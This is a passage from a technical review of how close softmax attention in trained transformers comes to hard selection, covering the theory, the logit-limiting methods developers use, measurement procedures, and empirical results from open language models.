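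How quickly attention approaches hard selection depends on the optimiser. Vasudeva and colleagues study normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length. This removes the slowdown from saturation, so the norm of W grows in proportion to t and the weight on losing tokens shrinks exponentially. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, also adapts its step sizes, so attention may approach hard selection faster in practice than the logarithmic rate of plain gradient descent suggests.

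*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studies a task closer to language modelling. The input is a list of random vectors, and the last one is correlated with a single earlier vector. The model has to find that earlier vector and output the one that follows it. Small transformers learned to do this with a previous-token head and an induction head, and both heads became sharp as the loss dropped.

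For their theorem, Gonon and colleagues fix the previous-token head and the value matrix and train only W, using square loss. If the loss goes to zero and some technical conditions hold, the smallest gap grows as ½ ln t. Ignoring constants, the gap would be 6.9 after a million steps, which guarantees the right token only half the attention weight in a row of 1,000 tokens. In some of their runs, W had not fully aligned with W* when training ended.

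| Study | What is trained | Main conditions | Growth of the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarzanagh and colleagues | Query vector | One training sequence, equally useful losers | Unbounded, no rate given |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | W | Nearly orthogonal tokens, equally useful losers, small start, normalised steps | Proportional to t |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | W and the output layer | Gaussian tokens with a longer relevant token, steps that shrink over time | Proportional to ln t |
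| Gonon and colleagues | W | Induction task, loss goes to zero, technical conditions | ½ ln t |

### Selection that the task does not require

In these results, selecting one token is the best way to reduce the loss. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, show that training can produce hard selection even when an even spread would work just as well. They train the logits and the values together, which creates a feedback loop. A token with more weight receives larger updates to its value, which makes the value more useful and raises the token's logit further.

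With logistic loss, which keeps falling as confidence in the right answer grows, this process ends with all the weight on one token. The theorem guarantees only a slow rate: the other tokens' weights, relative to that token's, fall at least as fast as about 1/ln t. With square loss, the error shrinks quickly, and the feedback stops before attention becomes hard. Replacing softmax with separate sigmoid functions removes the effect, because a token's logit no longer depends on how its usefulness compares with the average.

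Varre and colleagues found a similar difference between two language models with 7 billion parameters, one using softmax attention and the other sigmoid attention. The softmax model's heads put a larger share of their weight on the top token. The theory also suggests one way attention sinks could arise. If a head must produce the same output at many positions, the attention rows for those positions can all converge on the same token, even though a spread of weights could produce that output.

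This preference can make a model fragile. Varre and colleagues trained classifiers on sequences in which every token revealed the correct label. When a softmax model had only one layer and one head, an attacker could easily reverse its prediction by changing a single token. Adding heads and layers reduced this weakness, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

Image models also provide evidence. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, for 400 epochs and measured how widely attention spread over the patches. Their measure, 1/Σαⱼ², equals m when m patches share the weight equally. It fell as the norm of the final layer's query-key matrix grew. This matches the theory but does not show that norm growth caused the concentration or that attention would eventually settle on one patch.

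### When a blend is better

A linear output layer favours a single token, but feed-forward layers are not linear. Tarzanagh and colleagues construct an example in which the output layer subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the head's output. Suppose two tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1 and usefulness 1 and 0.9, and the penalty is half the squared length. If the first token has weight α, the quantity to maximise is

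α + 0.9(1 − α) − 0.5(α² + (1 − α)²)

The maximum is at α = 0.55. The best logit gap is therefore only ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2, and widening it would increase the loss.

For longer rows, Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that W has two parts. One grows without limit and drives the weights of unwanted tokens to zero, while the other stays finite and sets the proportions among the remaining tokens. The result can be very sparse without being average-hard, since the remaining weights need not be equal. In 500 small random problems for each vector size, this description predicted the direction of the trained matrix much better than one based on a single winner. Its average correlation with the trained matrix was above 0.99 at the larger vector sizes.

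### How developers limit the logits

Weight decay opposes norm growth by shrinking every parameter by a small fraction λ at each step. In the random-walk model, if each update has length a, the norm levels off at about a/√(2λ) instead of growing as √t. With a = 1 and λ = 0.001, the limit is about 22.

In preliminary experiments with small language models trained for only one epoch, Merrill and colleagues found that strong weight decay can stop norm growth. The threshold is unclear, because they place it between 0.001 and 0.01 but also conclude that growth is likely at 0.01, the default in PyTorch.

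Query-key normalisation rescales every query and key to a standard length. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describe models that use it. If the standard length is √d, the logits after division by √d lie between −√d and √d. For d = 128, these bounds are ±11.3, so the gap between two logits is at most 22.6. Multiplying the query matrix by a constant then no longer sharpens attention, but learned scale factors applied after the normalisation still can, and they can also raise the limit on the gap.

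Logit soft-capping replaces each logit s with C·tanh(s/C), which lies between −C and C. Google's *Gemma 2* report (2024) sets C to 50 for attention, so the gap between two logits stays below 100. Gemma 3 replaced this cap with query-key normalisation. A soft cap also breaks the shift invariance of softmax, so adding the same constant to every logit can change the attention weights. With C at 50, logits of 5 and −5 keep almost all of their gap, but logits of 100 and 90 become 48.2 and 47.3. In a row of 1,000 tokens where one logit is 100 and the others are 90, the cap reduces the top token's weight from 0.96 to 0.002.

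Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a clipping rule that leaves the attention formula unchanged but shrinks a head's query and key weights after an update if the head's highest logit exceeded 100. The rule does not limit how negative the other logits can be. If they stay above −100, the gap between the highest and lowest logits can be at most 200.

| Method and setting | Range of logits | Largest gap |
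|---|---|---|
| Query-key normalisation, d = 128, scale factors of 1 | −11.3 to 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Soft-capping at 50 | −50 to 50 | just under 100 |
| Clipping at 100 | No fixed lower limit | 200 if no logit is below −100 |

Attention can still be nearly hard at practical lengths under any of these limits. Even a gap of 22.6 can give one token half the weight in a row of about 7 billion, but only if every competing key points directly away from the query. If the competing keys are perpendicular to the query, the gap is 11.3, and that token's weight falls to one half at about 82,000 tokens.

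In Moonshot AI's training records, the highest attention logits quickly passed 1,000 in a medium-sized model trained without clipping. In Kimi K2, they rose rapidly to the clipping threshold of 100, then fell to a stable range after about 30% of training.

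## How can attention probabilities be tested against the hardmax regime?

Common bounds on the logits still allow nearly hard attention, so finding out whether a particular head is hard requires measurement. Anyone with an open-weight model can do this in five steps: choose inputs and lengths, record full attention rows, compute statistics for each row, test how hardmax changes the output, and repeat at greater lengths. The statistics measure how concentrated a head's weights are, but showing that the model would work the same way with hardmax requires replacing softmax.

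### Choosing inputs and recording rows

Ordinary text shows how a head behaves in normal use. A synthetic lookup task, such as a list of names and numbers followed by one of the names, has a known right answer, so a tester can check whether a sharp head attends to the right token. The tester can also lengthen the task with filler while keeping everything else the same.

The lengths tested must cover a wide range because the required gap grows only as ln n. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 0.7 to the gap, and going from 1,000 to 32,000 adds 3.5. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) read rows at a quarter, half, three quarters and the end of each context window, so one text supplied rows of four lengths. They analysed each window size separately because their model adjusts its position encoding to the window,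 and mixing sizes would have biased the trend.

Fast attention software such as FlashAttention does not store the full matrix of attention weights. *Counting on Thinking*, a 2026 study of how language models combine evidence, therefore reruns the same input with a slower "eager" implementation that returns them. Saving all the weights is rarely practical. For 32,768 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the full matrices take about 4.4 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, while one row from every head takes only 134 megabytes. Saving complete rows for a few query positions is better than saving the top ten weights for every position, because many small weights can add up.

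The most useful numbers to save are the logits that enter the softmax, after any scaling, position encoding or cap. They should be in 32-bit precision because bfloat16, a 16-bit format, rounds every weight above about 0.998 to 1. Subtracting the top weight from 1 can then give zero when the off-maximum mass is almost 0.002. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) computed logits and weights in 32 bits and used bfloat16 for the rest of the model.

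### What each statistic measures

The top weight, α₁, is the largest weight in a row. It does not show how many other positions share the remaining weight. It is also low for a head that averages evenly over several tokens, even if the head gives almost no weight to the others. Off-maximum mass is the total weight on positions below the highest logit, so it is close to zero for such a head if the ties are exact. When only one position has the highest logit, off-maximum mass equals 1 − α₁.

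The two largest weights give the logit gap:

γ = ln(α₁/α₂)

This works even if only the weights are available. But it covers only one competitor, and it is infinite if α₂ has underflowed to zero. If the top two positions tie, it is 0, and the gap has to be computed from the next distinct weight.

Entropy takes the whole row into account:

H = −Σ αⱼ ln αⱼ

The entropy H of an attention row is 0 when one position has all the weight and ln n when all n positions have equal weight. Its exponential, e^H, is the effective number of positions, which equals m when m positions share the weight equally. Neither number shows which positions have the weight, and rows with very different shapes can have the same entropy.

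*Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) also measures each head's average weight on the first token and on tokens a short distance from the query. If entropy and these averages are all low, the head may be selecting tokens from the middle of the text.

### Two rows with the same top weight

Suppose a short row has three positions with weights 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and a long row has 1,000 positions, with 0.90 on one and the remaining 0.10 spread evenly over the other 999.

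| Statistic | Short row | Long row |
|---|---|---|
| Top weight | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Off-maximum mass | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gap, ln(α₁/α₂) | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Entropy | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Effective number of positions | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Entropy divided by ln n | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Positions needed for 95% of the weight | 2 | 501 |
| Top weight after doubling the logits | 0.994 | 0.99999 |
| Top weight after halving the logits | 0.68 | 0.09 |

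The short row looks sharper when measured by entropy, but dividing entropy by ln n reverses the ranking. The long row's effective number is 2.8, close to the value of 3 for a row that splits its weight equally among three tokens, although such a row would perform a different computation.

Doubling the logits squares the ratio between any two weights. In the short row, the ratio of the top two weights rises from 15 to 225. In the long row, it rises from about 9,000 to 81 million, so the combined weight of the 999 competitors becomes negligible. Halving the logits takes the square root of each ratio, and the top weight falls far more in the long row because it has so many competitors.

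The effect of a longer context on the top weight depends on the logits of the added tokens. If each new token had the row's second-highest logit, the top weight in a context of 10,000 tokens would be 0.0015 for the short row and 0.47 for the long one. At 100,000 tokens, it would be 0.00015 and 0.08. If the new tokens had logits 20 below the highest, both rows would keep a top weight of 0.90 even at 100,000 tokens.

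A measurement at one context length cannot replace measurements at others. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (Yang and Li, 2026) used the pattern of gaps at about 4,000 tokens to predict how many tokens would hold a fixed share of the attention weight at 128,000 tokens. The prediction was off by a factor of more than 1.5.

### Allowing for near-ties

Hayase and Karakida note that if m positions tie for the highest logit, the top weight is at most 1/m and the entropy is at least ln m. A perfect average-hard head that averages ten tokens therefore has a top weight of 0.1. In trained models, the tokens a head averages may have nearly equal logits instead of identical ones, so each statistic needs a version that treats near-ties as ties.

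One test starts by grouping all positions whose logits are within a chosen tolerance, such as 0.1, of the highest. With that tolerance, the weights within the group differ by at most a factor of e^0.1, or about 10%. Three numbers then describe the row: the group's size, its combined weight, and the gap between its lowest logit and the highest logit outside it. For a row with logits (5, 4.99, 1), the group has two members, a combined weight of 0.99 and a gap of 3.99 to the third token, so attention is very close to an average of two tokens. The top weight alone, about 0.50, would suggest soft attention.

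The tolerance is a matter of judgement. If the logits fall in steps of 0.05, the gap beyond the group will be small, a sign that the group's boundary is arbitrary. Repeating the analysis with tolerances of 0.01 and 0.5 shows whether the conclusion depends on the tolerance.

### From weights to the head's output

The next step is to compute the head's output twice from the same logits and values, once with softmax and once with hardmax. Yang and Li give an exact formula for the difference. If a head keeps only some positions and rescales their weights to sum to 1, its output changes by

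(omitted weight) × (average kept value − average omitted value)

where both averages use the attention weights. With a single winner, this is the output error derived earlier. Suppose the winner has a weight of 0.90 and a value of 1. If the other values average 1, hardmax changes nothing. If they average 0, softmax returns 0.9 and the error is 0.1. If they average −1, the error is 0.2. All three cases have identical attention weights.

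The size of this difference is more informative when divided by the size of the softmax output. An error of 0.1 matters little when the output has length 5 but a great deal when it has length 0.1. A small ratio means that hardmax closely reproduces the head's output, but it does not measure how the remaining difference affects later layers.

### Why the test needs interventions

Yang and Li distinguish several properties that people often treat as one. A few large weights may hold only a small share of the total. Even when they hold most of it, omitting the other tokens' values can change the output. Preserving the output is also not always best for the task. In their model of retrieval, discarding a diffuse background of irrelevant tokens changes the output but can improve the answer.

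Zhu and colleagues flattened the attention weights of ten pretrained models in one test and sharpened them in another, choosing the strengths so that both tests changed the weights by the same average amount. Flattening increased the loss more than sharpening in seven models and less in two, and the tenth showed no clear difference. The heads' outputs changed by almost the same amount in both tests, so the size of that change did not predict which test would increase the loss more. Across 56 changes to one model, however, larger changes in the weights usually came with larger losses. Weight statistics are therefore useful for finding heads whose computation might survive hardmax, but confirming that it does requires changing the head and running the rest of the model.

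### Multiplying the logits

The gentler intervention is to multiply a head's logits by a constant c, such as 1.5, 2, 4 or 8, and record the output and the loss at each value. If the head is already close to hardmax, neither should change much as c grows. Values of c below 1 show how far the logits can shrink before the head's selection breaks down. The long row would look robust at c = 2 but fail at c = 0.5.

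The simplest method is to multiply the head's queries by a constant. Multiplying the keys instead can affect other heads, because many models share keys between heads. If the model normalises its queries or caps its logits, the constant has to come after that step.

Multiplying attention scores by a large constant c turns near-ties into clear winners. The row (5, 4.99, 1) stays almost evenly split between its first two tokens at c = 2, but the first token has a weight of 0.73 at c = 100 and 0.99995 at c = 1,000. By then, a head that averaged two tokens copies a single token. Merrill and colleagues multiplied every parameter by 1,000, which scales both queries and keys and so would turn a score gap of 0.00001 into 10 for inputs of unchanged size. This also scaled the value matrices and feed-forward layers, so their test did not isolate attention.

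Rescaling a whole model is harder to interpret than rescaling one head, because a failure may come from a few sensitive heads, or from changes that build up across layers, even if most heads are nearly hard. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tried lowering the softmax temperature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to help it find a relevant passage among distracting ones. This did not solve the problem, and the paper's explanation is that the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1.

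### Replacing softmax with hardmax

The stricter intervention replaces softmax with average-hard attention and leaves every parameter unchanged. It is best to start with one head, then move to all the heads in one layer, and finally to the whole model.

1. Run the model with softmax and record its loss on each block of text.
2. Replace softmax in the chosen head or layer for every query position. Earlier layers keep softmax, so the logits at this point are the same as before.
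3. Let later layers compute new logits from the changed vectors and apply softmax as usual. If they use hardmax too, it has to act on these new logits.
4. Record the loss on the same blocks and subtract the original loss.

Zhu and colleagues used this design to compare softmax with other ways of weighting the same positions. They measured the average next-token loss on 97 blocks of 2,048 tokens and resampled the blocks 5,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so adding Δ to the loss multiplies perplexity by e^Δ, and an increase of 0.01 in the loss raises perplexity by about 1%.

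The average loss over all tokens can hide a serious failure. If a head matters for one token in a hundred and hardmax raises the loss on those tokens by 1, the average rises by only 0.01. The loss on the tokens that depend on the head, such as the answers in a lookup task, is more informative. Comparing the full next-token probabilities before and after switching to hardmax can also reveal effects that the loss misses.

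The increase in loss under hardmax also needs to be compared with the increase from removing the head, for example by replacing the head's output with its average over the data. A hardmax increase of 0.0001 is good evidence that hardmax approximates the head well if removal raises the loss by 0.05, but not if removal also raises it by only 0.0001.

The effects of replacing individual heads can't simply be added together, because other heads may compensate when one changes and small errors can grow through later layers. A claim about the whole model therefore needs a test that replaces every head at once. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) ran such a test while training a 77-million-parameter language model to use hard attention. The model trained with a smooth substitute for the hard operation. Switching to the exact hard operation changed the loss greatly early in training, but very little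 late in training.

Retraining a model after replacing its soft attention weights tests whether it can learn to work without them, rather than whether it relied on them before. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced heads with fixed attention patterns. The statistic that best predicted how much replacing one head would immediately degrade the model was not the best one for choosing which heads to replace when training continued.

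### Common mistakes

Averaging over heads before computing entropy can make hard heads look soft. If eight heads each put all their weight on a different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their average is spread over eight tokens and has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averages the heads in a layer first because its aim is to compare tokens, so its entropies do not show whether individual heads are hard. Averaging over rows can also mislead, because a mean top weight of 0.5 can come from a head that is completely hard on half its rows and diffuse on the rest. A histogram of the top weights is therefore safer than their mean.

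Short rows have high top weights by chance. A row with one position always has a top weight of 1, and random weights drawn uniformly over four positions have an average top weight of 0.52. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used simulated random attention to decide when a model's weight on one particular token was above chance. The threshold fell from 0.72 with a context of four tokens to 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with 16. Zhu and colleagues excluded rows with fewer than 64 positions from their row statistics.

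The first token often acts as an attention sink, receiving most of the weight. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows one head in Gemma 3 4B that focuses intensely on the first token and another that attends almost only to the query's own position. Both have low entropy, but neither retrieves information from elsewhere in the text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) excludes sinks when calculating how heads divide their attention. Each statistic is worth reporting both with and without the first token. For example, a row with 0.95 on the first token and 0.03 and 0.02 on two others looks hard, but without the first token the remaining weights renormalize to 0.6 and 0.4. This adjustment applies only to the statistics, because removing the sink from the model would change its computation.

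Rounding can create exact ties between logits. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.03 apart, so logits of 5 and 4.99 both become 5. Hardmax then averages two tokens instead of selecting one. Hayase and Karakida found exact ties in roughly 3% to 9% of rows and excluded those rows from their averages. Counting tied rows separately is better for a hardness test, because excluding them could remove the heads that average over ties.

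Unnormalised entropy can rise with length even if a head's behaviour stays the same. A uniform row has an entropy of 4.6 at 100 tokens and 9.2 at 10,000. Li and colleagues correct for this by dividing by ln n, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. But if a head always splits its weight equally between two tokens, its normalised entropy falls from 0.15 to 0.075 over the same lengths, so the head appears to become sharper. Its effective number of positions stays at 2, so it is useful to report this number alongside normalised entropy.

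### A criterion for calling a head hard

No standard threshold exists, so a tester has to choose one before looking at the results. A reasonable rule is to call a head hard on a given type of input, up to a given length, if it meets these conditions at every length tested:

- In at least 95% of rows with 64 or more positions, the top group holds at least 99% of the weight, using a tolerance of 0.1.
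- Replacing softmax with equal weights on that group, in every row, raises the loss by less than a tenth as much as removing the head does. This should hold on the tokens that depend on the head and remain true after allowing for sampling error.

The 99% threshold limits the error from tokens outside the group to at most 2% of the length of the longest value vector. The size of the group shows whether the head selects one token or averages several. Heads whose top token is usually the first in the sequence belong in a separate category. The tester has to repeat the replacement with a tolerance of zero before claiming that exact hardmax is enough.

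A head that meets only the weight condition has concentrated attention, but the model still depends on the small weights or on differences within the group. A head that meets only the loss condition can work with hard attention on these inputs, although its own attention is soft. If removing the head has no measurable effect on the loss, the test is inconclusive.

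## How close to hardmax are trained language models?

Large language models often put most of an attention row's weight on one token, but that token is usually the first in the sequence. On average, the remaining weight spreads over about a dozen others. Small transformers trained on a single algorithmic task come closer to hard attention, although some also rely on soft weights. Most of the evidence consists of logits and attention weights, because few researchers have tried replacing softmax in a trained model.

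### Counting the tokens near the top

The logit gap depends on a single competitor, so it does not show how crowded the top of a row is. Hayase and Karakida therefore count positions. Let Nₙ(t) be the number of positions in a row of length n whose logits are within t of the highest, including the top position itself. They define a scale

Λₙ = sup ln Nₙ(t) / t

where the supremum runs over all t > 0. Equivalently, Λₙ is the smallest number for which Nₙ(t) never exceeds e^(Λₙt).

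In the row (5, 3, 1), two scores are within 2 of the top score and all three are within 4. The ratios are (ln 2)/2 = 0.35 and (ln 3)/4 = 0.27, so Λ is 0.35. If all the other scores are exactly Δ below the top score, the count jumps from 1 to n at t = Δ, and Λₙ is (ln n)/Δ. This is the critical β found earlier for that pattern of scores.

Hayase and Karakida prove that Λₙ is the critical scale for any pattern of scores with a single highest logit. Suppose first that β is far below Λₙ, and let g be the gap at which the ratio reaches its maximum. There are e^(Λₙg) tokens within g of the top score, and each has at least e^(−βg) times the top token's weight, so the top token's weight is at most e^(−(Λₙ−β)g). If there are many such tokens, this bound is close to zero. If there are only a few, g is small compared with 1/β, so their weights are nearly equal. In both cases, softmax barely separates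 the top two tokens.

When β is above Λₙ, the total weight of the row, measured in units of the winner's weight, is

Σ e^(−β(M − sⱼ)) = β ∫ e^(−βt) Nₙ(t) dt ≤ β/(β − Λₙ)

because Nₙ(t) is at most e^(Λₙt). The winner's weight is the reciprocal of this sum, so it is at least 1 − Λₙ/β. A β ten times as large as Λₙ guarantees a weight of 0.9, and as the ratio grows further the entropy of the row tends to zero.

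In trained models, the change is gradual. Hayase and Karakida recomputed the weights for 45,467 rows from Qwen-7B-Chat, a 2023 Alibaba model, at different multiples of each row's Λₙ.

| β as a multiple of Λₙ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median top weight | about 0.001 | 0.15–0.20 | 0.40–0.45 | 0.62–0.64 | about 0.96 |

### How the scale grows in two models

If Λₙ grows as a power of ln n, then β has to grow as the same power to avoid both extremes. Hayase and Karakida estimated this exponent in two settings and compared it with the exponent of the best temperature schedule.

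For Qwen-7B-Chat, they used four books and five scientific papers, and examined attention rows from all 32 heads in each of the 32 layers. The context windows were 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, compared with 8,192 in training. To find the best schedule, they multiplied the logits of queries beyond position 8,192 by a power of ln n/ln 8,192 and looked for the exponent that gave the lowest perplexity.

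The second model was a GPT with 124 million parameters and a context of 1,024 tokens, trained from scratch on two collections of web text. It learned a separate β for every context length n, and a power of ln n was fitted to the learned values.

| Model and text | Window or training step | Exponent of Λₙ | Exponent of best β | Rows with exact ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, books | 16,384 tokens | 2.31 | 2.5 | 7.4% |
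| Qwen-7B-Chat, books | 32,768 tokens | 1.76 | 2.0 | 8.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, papers | 16,384 tokens | 2.33 | 2.5 | 6.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, papers | 32,768 tokens | 1.74 | 2.0 | 7.2% |
| GPT, SlimPajama | step 25,000 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 2.8% |
| GPT, SlimPajama | step 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 6.0% |
| GPT, OpenWebText | step 25,000 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 4.0% |
| GPT, OpenWebText | step 100,000 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 5.7% |

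In every row, the two exponents differ by less than 0.3 and fall on the same side of 1. This agreement supports the theory because the first exponent comes from attention scores and the second from perplexity or a learned temperature.

Hayase and Karakida's experiment also counts against a universal log n rule. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, adopted that rule partly because of a similar experiment with learned temperatures. Nakanishi fitted a multiple of log n plus a constant, while Hayase and Karakida left out the constant because their model already had one in each head. When they included it, the best exponent varied between checkpoints and equalled 1 in only 3 of 28 cases.

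The exponents come from a narrow range of lengths. Within each Qwen window, n only quadruples. Λₙ rises by about 43% in the shorter window and 28% in the longer one. The GPT results also depend on which positions are included in the fit. On OpenWebText, the exponent of the learned β rises from 0.38 to 0.62 as the shortest length in the fit increases from 10 to 200. Each GPT configuration had only one training run.

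In Qwen, the group of tokens that determines Λₙ became smaller and tighter as the context grew. The group cannot keep shrinking indefinitely because it always has at least two members, so the measured exponents may not hold for much longer contexts.

### From the scale to hardness

These exponents describe how fast the β needed for separation grows with length, not how hard attention is. A head with an exponent of 2 could be sharp at every length tested, or diffuse at all of them. Comparing Λₙ with the model's own β is more informative. The scores already include the division by √d, so the model's own β is 1 unless it applies a length-dependent multiplier.

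Hayase and Karakida illustrate their averages with the row closest to the mean. For Qwen processing a book at 32,768 tokens, this row has a Λₙ of about 4.2 because four tokens, including the top one, are within 0.33 of the highest logit. At β = 1, each of the other three has at least 72% of the top token's weight, so the top weight cannot exceed 0.32. A β of about 42 would guarantee a top weight of 0.9. In the corresponding row for the small GPT, six tokens, including the top one, are within 1.09 of the highest logit. This limits the top weight to 0.37 at β = 1, though this model may have learned a different β.

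These figures rule out selection of a single token in those two rows, but attention could still be averaging over a few tokens. A high Λₙ can come from a diffuse row or from a near-tie between a few tokens that lead the rest by a wide margin. For example, in the row (5, 4.99, 1), Λ is 69, far above the β of 1, yet the first two tokens hold 99% of the weight. Distinguishing the two cases requires the combined weight of the top group, which the study does not report.

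The exact ties, which make Λₙ infinite, are also ambiguous because they can come from averaging heads or from rounding. The GPT was trained in bfloat16, so rounding may explain some of its ties. Hayase and Karakida describe the tied rows in Qwen as attention-sink rows, which suggests that few of them belong to heads that perform counting.

The temperature sweep on Qwen also tests mild sharpening. At the end of a 32,768-token window, the best exponent, 2, multiplies the logits by 1.33. An exponent of 2.5 multiplies them by 1.43 and gave higher perplexity. If every head were close to hardmax, such small changes would hardly matter. Beyond its training length, Qwen apparently performs best with somewhat sharper attention, but not the sharpest possible. The perplexity estimates have standard errors of up to 10%, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

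### Entropy with and without the first token

Attention in the Llama models looks quite sharp when judged by average entropy. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured this in *Contribution Weights* across all layers and heads on educational web text, first for complete attention rows and then without the first token, the usual attention sink.

| Model | Average weight on first token | Entropy of full row | Entropy without first token | Effective positions without first token |
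|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.63 | 1.40 | 2.42 | 11 |
| Llama 3B | 0.71 | 1.21 | 2.54 | 13 |
| Llama 8B | 0.71 | 1.21 | 2.61 | 14 |

The last column is the exponential of the average entropy, which is at most the average of the effective numbers for individual rows. For comparison, the exponential of the full-row entropy is only 3.4 for the 8B model.

Most of the apparent sharpness therefore comes from the first token. A row that puts 71% of its weight there and spreads the rest with an entropy of 2.61 has a total entropy of 1.37, close to the measured 1.21. The total is this low even though the remaining weight is spread over about 14 tokens.

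An average of 0.71 also means that at least 42% of the rows in the 8B model give the first token more than half the weight. Many of these rows may be mathematically close to hardmax. But with hardmax, such a head would copy only the first token's value, which is not the kind of lookup theorists usually have in mind. In the typical Qwen row, no token had a comparable share of the weight, perhaps because the model, text length or treatment of ties differed.

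Attention outside the first token is still far from uniform. Uniform causal attention over 512 tokens, the maximum sequence length in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's main experiments, would have an average entropy of about 5.2. An entropy of 2.6 is about halfway between that and zero, the entropy when all attention goes to one token.

Accounting for the value vectors makes the result slightly more concentrated. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define a token's contribution as its share of the layer's output, taking into account the length and direction of its value vector. Excluding the first token, the entropy of these contributions in the 8B model is 2.27, equivalent to about 10 effective tokens. The first token receives 71% of the attention weight but supplies 14% of the output.

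### Differences between heads

Averages like these can hide a minority of heads that are very close to hardmax. Full distributions of the largest attention weight, by head and layer, are hard to find for current open models, but several studies show how much heads differ.

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored the heads of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by how strongly they retrieve information from distant text. Only a small share scored highly, and almost all of those were in the later half of the layers. The scores varied little between documents, so a head's role seems fairly stable. The location of the high-scoring heads agrees with earlier work by Urrutia and colleagues, who found that in many models the heads in early layers respond mainly to position and those in deeper layers to content. Their small number also fits the Gemma measurements, in which only a few heads had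 a wide enough logit spread to select one token from thousands.

Some early heads can also be close to hardmax. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examined the first attention layer of a language model on web text. At position 500, one head attended mainly to its own position. The part of its score that compares tokens ranged from about −50 to 100 for identical tokens, while the part that depends on position ranged from about −40 to 0. For some tokens, a match therefore outweighs any difference in position by tens of logits, enough to put almost all the weight on matching tokens. Another head in the same layer spread its weight over the nearest tokens.

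A head can have a high retrieval score without being close to hardmax, since it can find the right passage and still divide its weight among the tokens in it. These studies make it unlikely that one description fits every head in a model. A proof that assumes hard attention in every head has much weaker support than a claim about a few retrieval heads.

### Replacing softmax

Published results of the hardmax replacement test seem to be rare for large pretrained models, and the saturation measurements described earlier are no substitute.

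There is more evidence that trained models can ignore many tokens. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) cites two systems, RetrievalAttention and MagicPIG, that keep the keys and values of a trained softmax transformer in main memory and read only a small fraction of them for each query. But this is compatible with soft attention, because the model can still mix the values it reads. For example, top-k attention with k = 100 can work well in a model that would fail with k = 1.

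A token's attention weight also does not fully show whether the token can be dropped. Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the values of low-ranked tokens to zero in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ranking the tokens by attention weight worked worst, and including the length and direction of the value vectors worked best. This confirms that a token with a small weight can matter, but the result does not transfer directly to top-k attention. Their ranking averages each token's weight over all later queries, whereas top-k attention chooses tokens separately for every query.

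Zhu and colleagues tested an approximation designed to stay close to softmax in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. In one setting, scores on six standard tasks changed by an average of 0.11 percentage points and by at most 0.26. If hardmax caused similarly negligible changes, it would be an excellent approximation to softmax for those tasks.

Nakanishi found that switching from softmax to Scalable-Softmax during or after pretraining could help models handle longer inputs somewhat, though not as well as models that had used it from the start. This supports using sharper attention on long inputs, but Scalable-Softmax is still a form of soft attention rather than hardmax.

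Brösamle trained language models that start with a soft substitute for hard attention, which is gradually hardened until attention is fully hard at the end of training. All queries and keys contain only −1 and 1. With hard attention, each query retrieves the value from the latest earlier position whose key matches it exactly, or zero if no key matches.

These models had up to 834 million parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They show that language modelling with hard attention is possible, but from 77 million parameters upwards, they only matched the loss of softmax transformers that had 55% to 57% as many parameters. The hard-attention models were also worse than softmax transformers at copying rare phrases from earlier in a document and at finding a number hidden in repetitive text.

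The drop in efficiency doesn't measure how much ordinary models depend on soft weights, because exact binary matching is stricter than hardmax and the training method has its own problems. About 10% of the heads in the largest model never found a match, and giving the 77-million-parameter model five times as much training data lowered its loss but made its recall worse.

Hard attention had a clear advantage on a synthetic task. Brösamle trained tiny two-layer models to memorise 8 pairs of tokens and recall the second token of each pair from the first. With hard attention, they still recalled almost perfectly from lists of 4,096 pairs. The soft substitute, with the same training length, worked only up to a few hundred pairs. Setting its small gate values to zero at test time largely restored its accuracy at 4,096, so the errors came from small weights on the wrong tokens. An ordinary softmax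 transformer learned the same two-step lookup but also put some weight on other tokens.

However, successfully training a model with a restricted form of attention doesn't show that standard models attend that way. Xue and colleagues trained models whose attention patterns were the same for every input. On a set of language-understanding tasks, these models kept over 92% of the average accuracy of standard ones, although guessing scores about 40%. This result doesn't imply that standard attention ignores its input.

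### Turning trained models into programs

The strongest support for selection comes from small models trained on one task. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from such models automatically. Their method has two steps:

1. They rewrite the transformer as a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP whose variables refer directly to tokens and positions. The translation is exact if every layer normalisation can become a linear operation.
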